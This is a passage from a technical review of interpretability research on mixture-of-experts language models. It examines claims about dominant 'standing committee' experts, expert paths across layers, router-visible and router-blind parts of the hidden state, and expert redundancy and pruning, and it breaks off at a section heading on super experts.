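Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that the same few experts dominate whatever the subject. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, which they grouped into nine areas such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each area, they ranked the experts by the average weight the router gave them.

An expert was a candidate for its layer's "standing committee" if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the areas (at least eight of the nine), where $k$ is the number of experts the model selects per token. The researchers then kept the candidates that best combined a high average rank with a stable rank.

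The committees had one to five members. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. Different areas also had nearly the same top experts, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models. In OLMoE, this means that two areas typically shared more than seven of their top eight experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two shared experts, but the committee still appeared among its routed experts.

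The share of weight is less striking than the overlap. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token, so if it always selected the same six and weighted them equally, any four of them would receive 66.7% of the weight. The table shows the same comparison for the layer with the highest committee share in each model.

| Model | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Share if all selected experts had equal weight |
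|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |

The committees therefore do not dominate the other selected experts by much. Why the router selects the same experts for such different subjects needs explaining.

### One position in an exam prompt

Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token by default. Prompts in a multiple-choice exam often end with the same cue, such as "Answer:", and the model is about to produce a letter whatever the subject. Muennighoff and colleagues found that routing in OLMoE's later layers depends more on the token the model is about to predict than on the one it has just read. Similar routing across subjects at the last token is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about how the model routes the words of the question.

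OLMoE's routing on C4 is also evidence against a committee that dominates everywhere. With an even load across all tokens, three of its 64 experts would receive about 5% of the routing weight, far below the committee's 44%. The load on C4 is not perfectly even, but experts with a combined share near 44% would have stood out.

Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 passages from C4. They again found committees of one to four experts, which received 12% to 66% of the routing weight. This suggests that the pattern does not depend on multiple-choice questions. But they grouped the passages into ten languages, so the analysis did not test whether the committee is the same across subjects.

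The members also changed. In the 14 layers for which the paper lists C4 committees, those committees have 28 members in total, and only 8 also belong to the exam committee for the same layer. Chance would produce about one match, so some experts seem to be heavily used on both kinds of text, but most of the committee depends on the text.

The group's membership also depends on the method. When the researchers repeated the analysis on OLMoE with six experts selected per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained. With 12 or more experts, fewer than 30% remained.

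Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the committee handles reasoning and grammar while other experts supply subject knowledge. They base this on a chart linking words to committee members, in which "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated the same members and technical terms did not. But the chart included only links that appeared in at least three of the nine areas, and few chemical symbols or financial terms are common in three areas. It would therefore favor general words even if the committee also handled technical ones.

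### What happens when the committee is masked?

The researchers tested whether the committee matters by blocking it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and spreading its weight over the remaining experts.

| Layer masked | Committee members | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

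The share of correct answers fell to between 0.03 and 0.19 across all 11 layers tested. In layer 10, blocking a single expert cut that share from 0.39 to 0.09.

These experts clearly matter for the exam. With layer 26 masked, only about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct. But a model that had lost only its knowledge or its ability to reason should still get about 25% by guessing among four options. The masked model may instead have lost the ability to produce an answer in the expected form. That would make sense, because the committee was identified at the position where the answer begins.

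Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they made no comparison with other experts. A fair test would block experts outside the committee that had equal routing weight on the same prompts. If the damage were similar, it would show that the model needs its highest-weighted experts, but not that a general-purpose group has a special role.

Some models include shared experts, which are designed to be a general-purpose group. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these contribute to answering factual questions. With all its usual experts, Qwen1.5-MoE ranked the correct answer among its top ten predictions 85% of the time. This fell to 3% with only the shared experts and to zero with only the top routed expert. With the shared experts and the top routed expert together, it was 82%.

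Li, Wang and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which shared experts do basic processing, such as recognizing that Canada is a country, and routed experts refine the result. The scores show that the model needs both kinds of expert, but not what each kind does. They also don't show which kind contributes more, because neither can do much alone.

### Does concentration rise with the number of experts?

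Wang, Xu and colleagues report that routing was most unequal in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the most experts, and suggest that larger pools strengthen the dominance of a small group. Their measure was the Gini coefficient. If a model always selected the same $k$ of its $N$ experts and weighted them equally, the coefficient would be

$$1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

It would therefore rise as routing became sparser, even if the model had no tendency to favor some selected experts over others.

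| Model | Selected per token | Coefficient if the same experts always share equally | Measured coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The formula accounts for almost all of the rise, and the gap between the last two columns shrinks. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have the same number of experts per layer but different coefficients, as their difference in sparsity predicts. The same formula gives 0.969 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.982 for Kimi K3. These three models are therefore not good evidence that concentration increases with the number of experts.

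Dong and colleagues' finding that the top 16 experts in DeepSeek-R1 differ largely between subjects provides a rough check at a much larger size. A committee of three experts common to all subjects would make up only 19% of each subject's top 16, so the finding is compatible with a small committee but not a large one. A better test would record routing on every token of varied text and compare models by how far their routing concentration exceeds what their sparsity alone would produce.

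### The same problem with different experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also doubt that experts have recognizable subjects, but for a different reason. They agree that routing differs between broad kinds of text. They compared 100 passages of web text with 100 of mathematical text in five models. Pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection, and passages with more similar hidden states also used more similar experts. They argue that this pattern does not hold at a finer level.

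Their first test used 60 reasoning models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. They ran the solutions through three mixture-of-experts models and, for each solution, found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. The sets for two reasoning models' solutions to the same problem had a Jaccard similarity of about 60%. This was no higher than the similarity for one reasoning model's solutions to different problems, and well below that for one reasoning model's repeated solutions to the same problem.

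So the way a solution is written seems to affect routing about as much as the problem it solves. The 60% similarity means little without knowing how many experts each set contained. Two random sets would also have a similarity of 60% if each contained three quarters of a layer's experts, and 33% if each contained half. Because every problem was mathematical, the test can't show whether mathematics uses different experts from, say, history.

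In a second test, the researchers found that the routing of a prompt does not predict the routing of the answer. They gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, three kinds of paired requests: two concepts explained in the same style, one concept explained in plain and in mathematical language, and competition problems to be solved in different languages. Once the model began to write, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. The test covers few prompts and only one model.

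In the third test, the late layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for a difficult exam question as for an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The researchers then used one handwritten paragraph to choose 12 of the 32 experts in each late layer, and removed the rest. Doing this in the last two layers raised the model's loss by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but the loss rose substantially when the text included answers as well as prompts.

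The model's chat format probably explains much of this collapse. gpt-oss-20b begins its answers with a fixed marker and stock phrases such as "We need to", so its late layers may be computing the same opening whatever the prompt. The collapse was weaker without the chat format, and it faded as the model wrote its answer. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which is not a reasoning model, showed no comparable collapse. These results are further reason to suspect that the standing committee partly reflects what a model is about to write, since the study that reported the committee also measured routing just before an answer.

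### What can a subject label tell an investigator?

Subject labels are most useful when applied to groups of experts and broad subjects. Over a long passage, the pattern of busy experts can help show whether the model is processing mathematics or code. Dong and colleagues needed only five examples from a programming benchmark to identify more than 90% of the 128 experts with the highest average router weights in each layer. These patterns therefore take little data to find, even in a model with 671 billion parameters.

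A subject label is much less informative about what a single expert does. Herbst and colleagues found a loose progression through the layers, from experts that assemble word pieces, through grammar and subject knowledge, to formatting. Any of these can look like a subject expert if a subject uses a particular kind of word or notation. Expert 57 in OLMoE's layer 1 activates on "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes word pieces that help complete rare chemical terms. It would probably activate often on chemistry texts, but deleting it might make the model worse at spelling chemical names without removing its knowledge of chemical reactions. Some experts in the middle and late layers are closer to subject experts, such as one in layer 4 that handles patent and legal citations, though that is a narrow part of law.

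To justify a label like "chemistry expert", an investigator would have to compare chemistry with other subjects in the same format, using both text the model reads and text it writes. Removing the expert should then harm chemistry answers more than removing another expert that is used equally often, and should leave answers on other subjects largely intact. Dong and colleagues came close to this standard for large groups of experts, but none of these studies met it for a single expert in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

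## Does the meaning lie in the path through many layers?

Even if single experts mostly have mixed roles, as Lasy and colleagues concluded, a sequence of experts might have a clear role. Two unrelated words could share an expert in layer 8 but go to different experts in layers 9 and 10. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) therefore argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the natural unit of explanation is the expert path, the sequence of experts that a token visits through successive layers. Paths seem to distinguish some uses of the same word. But the groups of tokens that share a path are so small that most would look coherent anyway, and the evidence on whole groups comes from one 21-billion-parameter model.

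### How earlier experts affect later routing

Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, the hidden state that reaches a router is the sum of the token's starting vector $x_0$, the outputs $a_c$ of the attention layers so far, and the outputs $m_c$ of the earlier expert layers. An expert's score is a dot product, so it splits into the same parts:

$$e_i \cdot h = e_i \cdot x_0 + \sum_c e_i \cdot a_c + \sum_c e_i \cdot m_c$$

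(This leaves out the rescaling before the router, which applies to all the parts in the same way.) *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to study OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B. It measures a part's influence by how much its contributions vary across experts, because only differences between scores affect which experts are selected. Contributions of 2, 2 and 2 to three experts have a variance of 0, while contributions of 3, 0 and 0 have a variance of 2.

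In OLMoE, the token's own vector strongly influenced routing in the first two layers, but this influence fell quickly afterward. Beyond the first few layers, the outputs of earlier experts usually influenced routing more than those of attention. The effects of a few experts lasted through much of the model. The influence of expert 9 in OLMoE's layer 1 peaked around layer 6 and again near layer 10, and that of expert 30 in layer 2 grew through the last layer.

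Li and colleagues also subtracted each layer-1 expert's contribution from the scores in layers 5, 10 and 15, and measured how far the selected experts moved in the ranking. Subtracting expert 9's contribution moved them much more than subtracting any other expert's. Expert 9 also controlled whether expert 14 in layer 4 ran, and the two had a large effect on later routing only when both were present.

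An expert can have a large influence by this measure without helping the router tell tokens apart. If it adds the same large vector to every token it processes, it pushes them all toward the same later experts. Some of the influential experts have extremely large outputs, so they may work partly like a fixed bias.

Javat and Kazakov tested how well this method predicts the effect of real interventions in ordinary mixture-of-experts models with 1.4 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.57 in one model family and 0.62 in the other, while a method that also used gradients reached 0.72 and 0.78. So the split is a reasonable guide to what affects a routing decision, but not a complete causal account.

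Engineers had already noticed that the expert chosen in one layer makes certain experts likely in the next. *Exploiting Inter-Layer Expert Affinity for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts Model Inference* (2024) measured these conditional probabilities in a 350-million-parameter model with 32 experts per layer, in order to place experts that often follow one another on the same processor. Successive routers receive similar hidden states, so both could be responding to the same feature, and the pattern does not show that the first expert causes the second choice.

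### Splitting the hidden state in two

Some directions in the hidden state have no effect on a router's scores, and Ye and colleagues use this to separate what a router can use from what it cannot. With $R$ for the matrix whose rows are the router's vectors, they write

$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad h_{\text{vis}} = VV^\top h, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions that span the row space of $R$, which is the set of all linear combinations of the router's vectors. The visible part of the hidden state is its projection onto that space, and the blind part is the remainder.

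Suppose a router has two experts with vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the hidden state is (3, 1). The visible part of the hidden state is (2, 2) and the blind part is (1, −1). The whole hidden state and the visible part both give scores of 4 and −4, while the blind part gives 0 for both experts.

This split needs no training, and the blind part contains exactly the directions that have no effect on the router's scores. The visible part corresponds less exactly to what determines routing, because it also includes directions that barely change the scores and any direction that raises them all equally. The blind part still affects the layer's output, since the selected experts process both parts.

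The visible part is usually much smaller. It has at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### What each part predicts

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, using about 2 million tokens of web text. The models were OLMoE, Granite-4-Tiny, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the router's top-ranked expert from each part.

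| Part of the hidden state | First choice in the same layer | First choice in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind | about 67% | 65–75% |

They interpret this as a hand-off in which the visible part is a control signal that selects the experts and then loses its relevance, while the blind part carries the content. In their account, the selected experts transform that content into the next layer's control signal, so the directions that control routing rotate from layer to layer.

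The 99% is mainly a check that the split works, because the visible part fully determines the scores. The 35% is well above chance, which would be about 1–3% under an even load. The 67% is the most informative figure, because the blind part cannot influence the current choice yet predicts it about as well as it predicts the next one. The two parts must therefore contain overlapping information, and predicting the next choice accurately does not show that the layer's experts prepared it.

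Geometry could also produce much of this pattern. Each router's visible part covers only 64 of OLMoE's 2,048 dimensions, or about 3%. If successive routers had unrelated vectors, about 97% of what the second router responds to would lie in the first router's blind part, even if the experts in between did nothing. The results do suggest that successive routers respond largely to different directions. Li and colleagues' removal test is more direct evidence that experts help to set up later choices, although it covers only one layer of one model.

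Ye and colleagues also found that router weights tend to be largest where the hidden state's values are largest. A probe given only the largest 2% of those values predicted the first-choice expert 31–78% of the time in the layers they list, compared with 1–6% for a random 2%. They conclude that each routing decision uses little information and has to be coarse, so fine distinctions can only come from combining layers. The probe was least accurate in the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, at 31–41%, compared with 47–61% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same number of experts per layer. Routing in the larger model may depend on a broader set of signals, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

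### Where are language, word identity and position?

The same team tested how much each part reveals about a token's language, its identity (among the 100 most common tokens) and its position in the text. In all six models, the blind part contained more information about all three than the visible part. The gap was widest in the middle layers, where the visible part contained little of this information, and narrower in the first and last layers. This agrees with Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that middle layers route different languages similarly.

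Bershatsky and Oseledets left open whether routers use position. The position result is relevant to that question because the visible part contains everything the router could use, and it reveals less about position than the blind part does.

However, the comparison strongly favours the blind part, because it has 89 times as many dimensions as the visible part in gpt-oss-20b. Almost any small part of the hidden state would reveal less than the rest of it. A random subspace of the same size as the visible part would be a fairer control, but Ye and colleagues did not report one for these three features. The visible part can also reveal less than the blind part and still carry some information. In Hayashi and colleagues' C programs, word identity still affected routing in the middle layers.

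### Three uses of a colon

To illustrate expert paths, Ye and colleagues followed 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some introduced a type in Python code, as in "a: int", some introduced a list or statement, and some separated hours from minutes. A plot of the first-choice expert at each layer shows visibly different routes for the three uses. The plot orders the experts the same way for all three, so the differences do not come from the layout.

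The token is always a colon, so its identity cannot explain the differences. But the three uses also occur in different kinds of text. One comes from code, one from ordinary prose, and one usually has digits on both sides. The router could be responding to these surroundings instead of the colon's function, and Ternovtsii and Bilak's "bank" example has the same problem. Comparing different uses of the colon within Python, such as type annotations and dictionary entries, would better test whether paths follow function.

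The plot also does not show that a path is needed. A single middle layer might separate the three uses almost as well as all 48 do. Researchers could check this by predicting each colon's use from one layer's expert, then from longer and longer paths.

### Are path groups purer, or only smaller?

The claim that paths are monosemantic rests on a larger analysis of gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through the model and recorded each token's first-choice expert in the nine layers from 8 to 16. They grouped tokens that shared the same expert in every one of those layers. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with that meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. Ye and colleagues describe these examples as representative of thousands of similar groups.

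With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are $32^9$ possible paths, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, which is 3.5 million for every token in the sample. If tokens took paths at random, we would expect only one or two pairs in the sample to share a path. Groups that contain several related words are therefore good evidence that routing follows a pattern across layers.

They are much weaker evidence that paths are a better unit than experts. Adding a layer to a path can only split the existing groups of tokens, so groups become less mixed on average as paths get longer, and a group of one token is always coherent. A fair test has to compare paths with other groupings that divide the tokens equally finely.

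Ye and colleagues compared the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state by using each to sort tokens into 32 clusters in each of the nine layers. They then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer, sampled 100 groups of each kind, and had an automated judge remove those that made no sense.

| Groups based on | Share judged interpretable | Distinct tokens in a sample of 10 |
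|---|---|---|
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |

All three kinds of group passed the screen equally well, so groups from the visible part were no more interpretable than the others. They did bring different words together, whereas groups from the blind part were coherent mostly because they repeated the same token. The paper's abstract calls the visible groups substantially more monosemantic, but the measurements support only the narrower claim that they are equally interpretable and less tied to particular words.

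The result is still useful, because a group that joins "overseas" with its Chinese equivalents is better evidence of shared meaning than ten copies of one word. But Ye and colleagues formed these groups by clustering hidden states, not from actual expert choices. They give examples of exact expert paths but no score for them. They also didn't apply the same screen to single experts, which would have tested the contrast in their title. Some of the extra variety could also come from the visible part's small size, since clustering on 32 dimensions may blur differences between words that 2,880 dimensions preserve. A random 32-dimensional subspace would again be a good control.

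The limits that Wang and colleagues derived for linear routers suggest a simpler explanation of coherent paths, which is that tokens tend to share a path if their hidden states stay similar from layer 8 to layer 16. The path would then roughly summarize the hidden states and have no meaning of its own. Expert use can also converge for reasons unrelated to meaning. When Wang and colleagues repeated the input text up to 12 times, the direction common to all its hidden states grew stronger, and texts on unrelated subjects used increasingly similar experts.

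### How many tokens share a path?

Ye and colleagues do not report what share of tokens belongs to groups of any given size. The best available figures come from *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026), which counts paths through all 24 layers of a 0.9-billion-parameter model with 16 experts per layer. With ordinary routing, 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different first-choice paths.

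These counts give a minimum for the number of tokens whose path no other token took. If $T$ tokens take $U$ distinct paths, at least $2U - T$ tokens have a path to themselves, because each shared path accounts for at least two tokens. In this sample, that minimum is about 5.35 million tokens, or 74%.

Gu and colleagues nevertheless describe tokens as clustering into a small fraction of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths. Any sample of this size would cover only a small fraction, because 7 million tokens can take at most 7 million paths. They also report a routing entropy of 22.20 bits, close to the maximum of 22.78 bits for a sample of this size. A larger sample would almost certainly reveal many more paths.

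Shorter paths have more tokens each. The table shows how quickly first-choice paths outnumber the tokens in a 10-million-token sample.

| Layers in the path | Possible paths, gpt-oss-20b | Average tokens per path | Possible paths, DeepSeek-V3 | Average tokens per path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 312,500 | 256 | 39,000 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 9,800 | 65,536 | 153 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 305 | 16.8 million | 0.6 |
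| 4 | 1.05 million | 9.5 | 4.3 billion | 0.002 |
| 9 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | under 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10²¹ | under 10⁻¹⁴ |

Actual paths are less evenly spread, so some groups would be much larger than these averages. Still, group size depends largely on path length, and paths of the same length give much smaller groups in DeepSeek-V3 than in gpt-oss-20b. Anyone comparing path purity across model sizes would therefore have to match group sizes.

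First-choice paths also leave out most of the experts that run. gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per layer, which gives 35,960 possible sets in each layer and about $10^{41}$ combinations over nine layers. If the first and second choices swap places, the path changes even though the same experts run. Small changes also accumulate across layers. If an irrelevant difference between two contexts changed the first choice 5% of the time in each layer, a nine-layer path would stay the same 63% of the time, and a path through DeepSeek-V3's 58 routed layers would stay the same only 5% of the time.

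Paths can be informative without matching exactly, since Antoine and colleagues' part-of-speech classifier could learn from partial similarities. When the classifier used only the first-choice expert in each layer, its accuracy fell by at most three percentage points, to between 72% and 88% across the six models. In three of the models, removing the early layers from the path reduced accuracy more than removing the late ones.

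### Training models to use fewer paths

Developers can also change the model so that tokens follow steadier paths. Gu and colleagues made each block of four consecutive layers share one router. The hidden state changes little from one layer to the next, so a shared router tends to select the same-numbered expert several times in a row.

Expert numbers are arbitrary in ordinary routing, so before comparing the two methods they renumbered the experts in each layer to match those in the previous layer as closely as possible. The average Jaccard similarity between the experts selected in successive layers was then about 79% with shared routers and 48% with separate ones. The sample contained 5.11 million different paths with shared routers, down from 6.26 million with separate ones. By the same calculation as before, at least 42% of tokens still took a path that no other token took.

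Average accuracy also rose, from 47.5% to 49.6% on eight benchmarks in the 0.9-billion-parameter model and from 48.4% to 50.3% on twelve in a 16-billion-parameter model. There is much less evidence about meaning. Word clouds for selected paths show punctuation, people's names, verbs of speaking and expressions of time. Gu and colleagues saw such themes with both kinds of routing and report that the themes were more concentrated with shared routers. They did not test whether labels for the paths predict new text.

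Another of their experiments is more promising for interpretability. They paused training after 1.25% of the planned steps, found the most common paths, and restricted the model to those for the rest of training.

| Paths allowed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% |
| 100 | 48.2% |
| 500 | 48.9% |
| No restriction | 48.7% |

A person could inspect 500 paths one by one, and each would have plenty of text for testing a label. But each path would handle 0.2% of all tokens on average, which is a lot for one narrow concept. Each path is in effect one large expert spanning the whole model, and whether it has a single role is again an open question.

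Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, kept separate routers and changed the training objective. One added term penalises experts that respond alike to the same token. Another is meant to encourage consistent paths. With $s_e$ for the router's probability for expert $e$ in one layer, and $s'_v$ for expert $v$ in the next, it rewards

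$$\sum_{e} \sum_{v \in T_e} s_e \, s'_v$$

where $T_e$ contains the $k$ experts in the next layer with the highest joint probability with $e$. For any one token, those $k$ experts are the same for every $e$, and the probabilities $s_e$ add up to 1. The sum therefore reduces to the total probability of the next layer's top $k$ experts. As written, the term rewards confident routing in each layer but does not favour any particular pairing of experts across layers.

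Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 1.1 billion parameters to test the terms separately, and fine-tuned existing models of 16 to 30 billion. Together, the two terms lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 2.7%. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 95.7% of 164 programming exercises, up from 92.1%, a gain of six problems. Hu and colleagues also report more decisive routing and less overlap between experts, but they did not examine whether people could understand the resulting paths.

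Javat and Kazakov give routers a running memory, which they call a persistent state. It is a list of 128 numbers for each token, and every layer adds a change to it. The memory does not make paths more regular, but its contribution to a later routing decision is exactly the sum of the contributions of those changes. For example, if the list favours one expert over another by 0.5, that might be the sum of 0.4 from layer 3, 0.3 from layer 5 and −0.2 from layer 9.

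The trained routers relied heavily on this list. Removing its contribution changed the selected pair of experts in 88% of decisions in one model family and 70% in the other. More than 90% of the list's contribution came from changes made before the most recent one, so looking only at neighbouring layers would miss most of that contribution.

But the record covers only the extra list, while the ordinary hidden state also influences routing. A summary of the ordinary hidden state, also limited to 128 numbers, predicted later routing slightly better than the list did. The numbers in the list also have no assigned meaning, so an auditor can learn which layers pushed the router towards an expert, but not what concept they were responding to. Javat and Kazakov do not claim that their results extend to larger models.

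### What does an investigator gain and lose?

Paths sort tokens into finer categories than single experts do. Recording the top-ranked expert in each of nine layers takes only nine small numbers per token and no extra network. Paths may separate uses of a word that a single expert mixes, or group together words from several languages. They could help find passages that the model processes in similar ways, especially if the search also accepts near matches.

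The main drawback of labeling paths instead of single experts is that the labels become hard to test. Each of the 768 experts in gpt-oss-20b receives enough text for an investigator to write a label from one sample and check it on another, but most long paths may never recur in the second sample. Short paths would recur often enough, but nobody appears to have measured how coherence changes with path length across groups of equal size, so it is unclear whether two or three layers already capture most of the benefit.

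Paths are also harder to remove than experts. Blocking all nine experts on one path in gpt-oss-20b also disrupts every other path that uses any of them. If load were even and choices in different layers were independent, about 25% of tokens would lose at least one of their first-choice experts. A more precise experiment would run the text once to find the tokens on the path, then run it again and block the nine experts only for those tokens. None of these studies tried this, so the evidence that paths have meaning is about which tokens the paths group together, not what the experts on those paths do.

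Ye and colleagues split the hidden state in models with up to 106 billion parameters, but they grouped tokens by path only in gpt-oss-20b. Some newer designs would make the analysis harder to repeat at larger scale. In DeepSeek-V4, for example, a path that starts in the hash-routed layers would separate most words from one another, and from their translations, before context could have any effect.

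## How far do experts duplicate one another, and does this grow with size?

Developers can delete half the experts from some models with hundreds of billions of parameters and lose almost no performance on one kind of task. But the same deletion can badly damage other abilities, so it is weaker evidence of duplication than it seems. It is also unclear whether larger models have a higher share of dispensable experts.

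Duplication makes an expert's label ambiguous and can prevent a removal test from revealing the expert's role. If five experts all close brackets, an investigator would have to find all five to delete that ability.

### Similar weights, similar outputs and replaceable experts

Two experts can have similar weights or similar outputs, or a model can work equally well without one of them, but none of these guarantees the others. Reordering an expert's neurons changes its weight matrices but not its output, so experts with very different weights can compute the same function. Experts with similar average outputs can still differ on every token. A model may also work equally well without an expert that resembles no other, because that expert contributes very little.

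Experts' weights do not look like near-copies of one another. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich et al., 2025) grouped the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B with two existing methods, which look for experts that behave alike or that the router scores alike. The weights of experts in the same group were much further apart than an expert's weights before and after instruction tuning. One of the methods also reorders neurons to match them up, and the experts within its groups were still far apart afterwards.

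Merging experts tests whether their outputs are alike. Suppose a merged expert replaces experts $i$ and $j$ and always returns the same mixture of their outputs, with a share $\alpha$ from expert $i$. If the router would have given expert $i$ a share $r$ of the pair's combined weight, the squared error on a token is

$$(g_i + g_j)^2\,(r - \alpha)^2\,\|E_i(h) - E_j(h)\|^2$$

Merging two experts should be harmless if their outputs are identical, because the error is then zero. When Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B by merging, its average coding score fell from 55.8% to between 36% and 40%. When they instead deleted half the experts by their own method, it fell only to 54.1%. But one merging method put dozens of experts into a single group, so its low coding score is evidence against large sets of duplicates and only weak evidence about pairs. That method did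 slightly better than deletion on multiple-choice questions.

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, measured outputs directly. For each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated every expert's average output and asked how many independent directions these averages occupy. With $\sigma_j$ for the strength of direction $j$, one of their measures is

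$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Wang and colleagues report three measures that never exceeded 63–65% of the number of experts in any layer, which they interpret as redundancy. One of these measures would equal 64 if 64 experts had average outputs of equal length at right angles to one another.

However, the measure also falls when some outputs are much longer than others. If one of those 64 perpendicular outputs were ten times as long as the rest, the result would drop from 64 to about 10, even though no two experts had become more alike. Some experts do have extremely large outputs, so a low value does not by itself show that experts duplicate one another. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

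### Experts with overlapping inputs

Experts could also overlap in the hidden states they receive. Tian, Xu and Li (2026) studied this in six models of 7 to 47 billion parameters in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*. For each expert, they found the 128 main directions of the hidden states that the router sends to it. They measured the average distance between two experts' sets of directions, then divided this by the typical distance between an expert's full set and the set for a small neighbourhood of its own inputs. A ratio well above 1 would mean that experts occupy separate regions, but it ranged from 0.78 to 1.06 in the 18 layers they tested.

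Experts therefore differ from one another about as much as one part of an expert's inputs differs from the whole. The ratio could be low because experts receive similar inputs, or because each expert's own inputs vary widely. The second explanation would fit the mixed roles that Lasy and colleagues reported.

The experts overlapped but were not interchangeable. Tian and colleagues measured how much of each hidden state lay outside the directions of its selected experts, then repeated the measurement for other sets of experts with a similar load. The part outside was larger for the other sets in all 18 layers, typically by 28%.

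Another test, in OLMoE, Mixtral and the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE, replaced one selected expert with the highest-scoring expert the router had not selected. The selected expert accounted for more of the remaining hidden state than its replacement in all 39 comparisons. Its advantage was smaller alongside the higher-ranked experts actually selected with it than alongside substitutes for them, because those higher-ranked experts already covered many of the same directions.

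If the experts already in use made another expert unnecessary, adding it should not improve next-token prediction. Adding lower-ranked experts improved prediction in 24 of the 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive. Two experts can process similar inputs and both be useful, so overlap between their inputs is a poor guide to which experts a developer can delete.

### Deleting half the experts

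Lasby and colleagues ran deletion tests on the largest models. Their method, REAP, scores each expert by

$$S_j = \text{average of } g_j \,\|E_j(h)\| \text{ over the tokens on which expert } j \text{ runs}$$

and deletes the experts with the lowest scores in each layer. Because the average covers only tokens on which the expert runs, a rarely used expert can survive if its output is strong. The table shows average scores before and after deleting half the experts, without further training. Kimi-K2 is an earlier model from the makers of Kimi K3.

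| Model | Total parameters | Coding | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 55.8% → 54.1% | 72.1% → 50.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 107 billion | 58.0% → 51.5% | 74.7% → 55.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 480 billion | 63.6% → 61.9% | 75.0% → 69.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.03 trillion | 63.1% → 62.4% | 78.0% → 64.3% |

The two largest models lost less than two points on coding. They also fixed bugs in real software projects about as well as before, with Qwen3-Coder-480B falling from 54.0% to 52.2% and Kimi-K2 rising from 55.4% to 57.6%.

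Which experts are deleted matters a great deal. When Lasby and colleagues instead deleted the half used least often, the average coding score fell to 1.0% in Qwen3-Coder-480B and 5.6% in Kimi-K2, so a rarely used expert can evidently be essential.

Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. They weighted each expert's output by how much the layer changes the token, using 25 example problems from a subject and the model's own answers. They kept 128 of the 256 experts in each layer and tested the model on eight benchmarks.

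| How Dong and colleagues chose the experts to keep | Average score |
|---|---|
| All experts kept | 67.2 |
| Their method, separately for each subject | 66.6 |
| Their method, one choice for all subjects | 61.5 |
| Highest total router weight, separately for each subject | 56.5 |
| Most frequently used, separately for each subject | 31.6 |
| At random | 17.4 |

If the experts in a layer were mostly copies of one another, keeping a random half should have worked fairly well. The poor result is therefore evidence against widespread duplication, although losing just a few unusual experts could also have caused it.

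### Super experts

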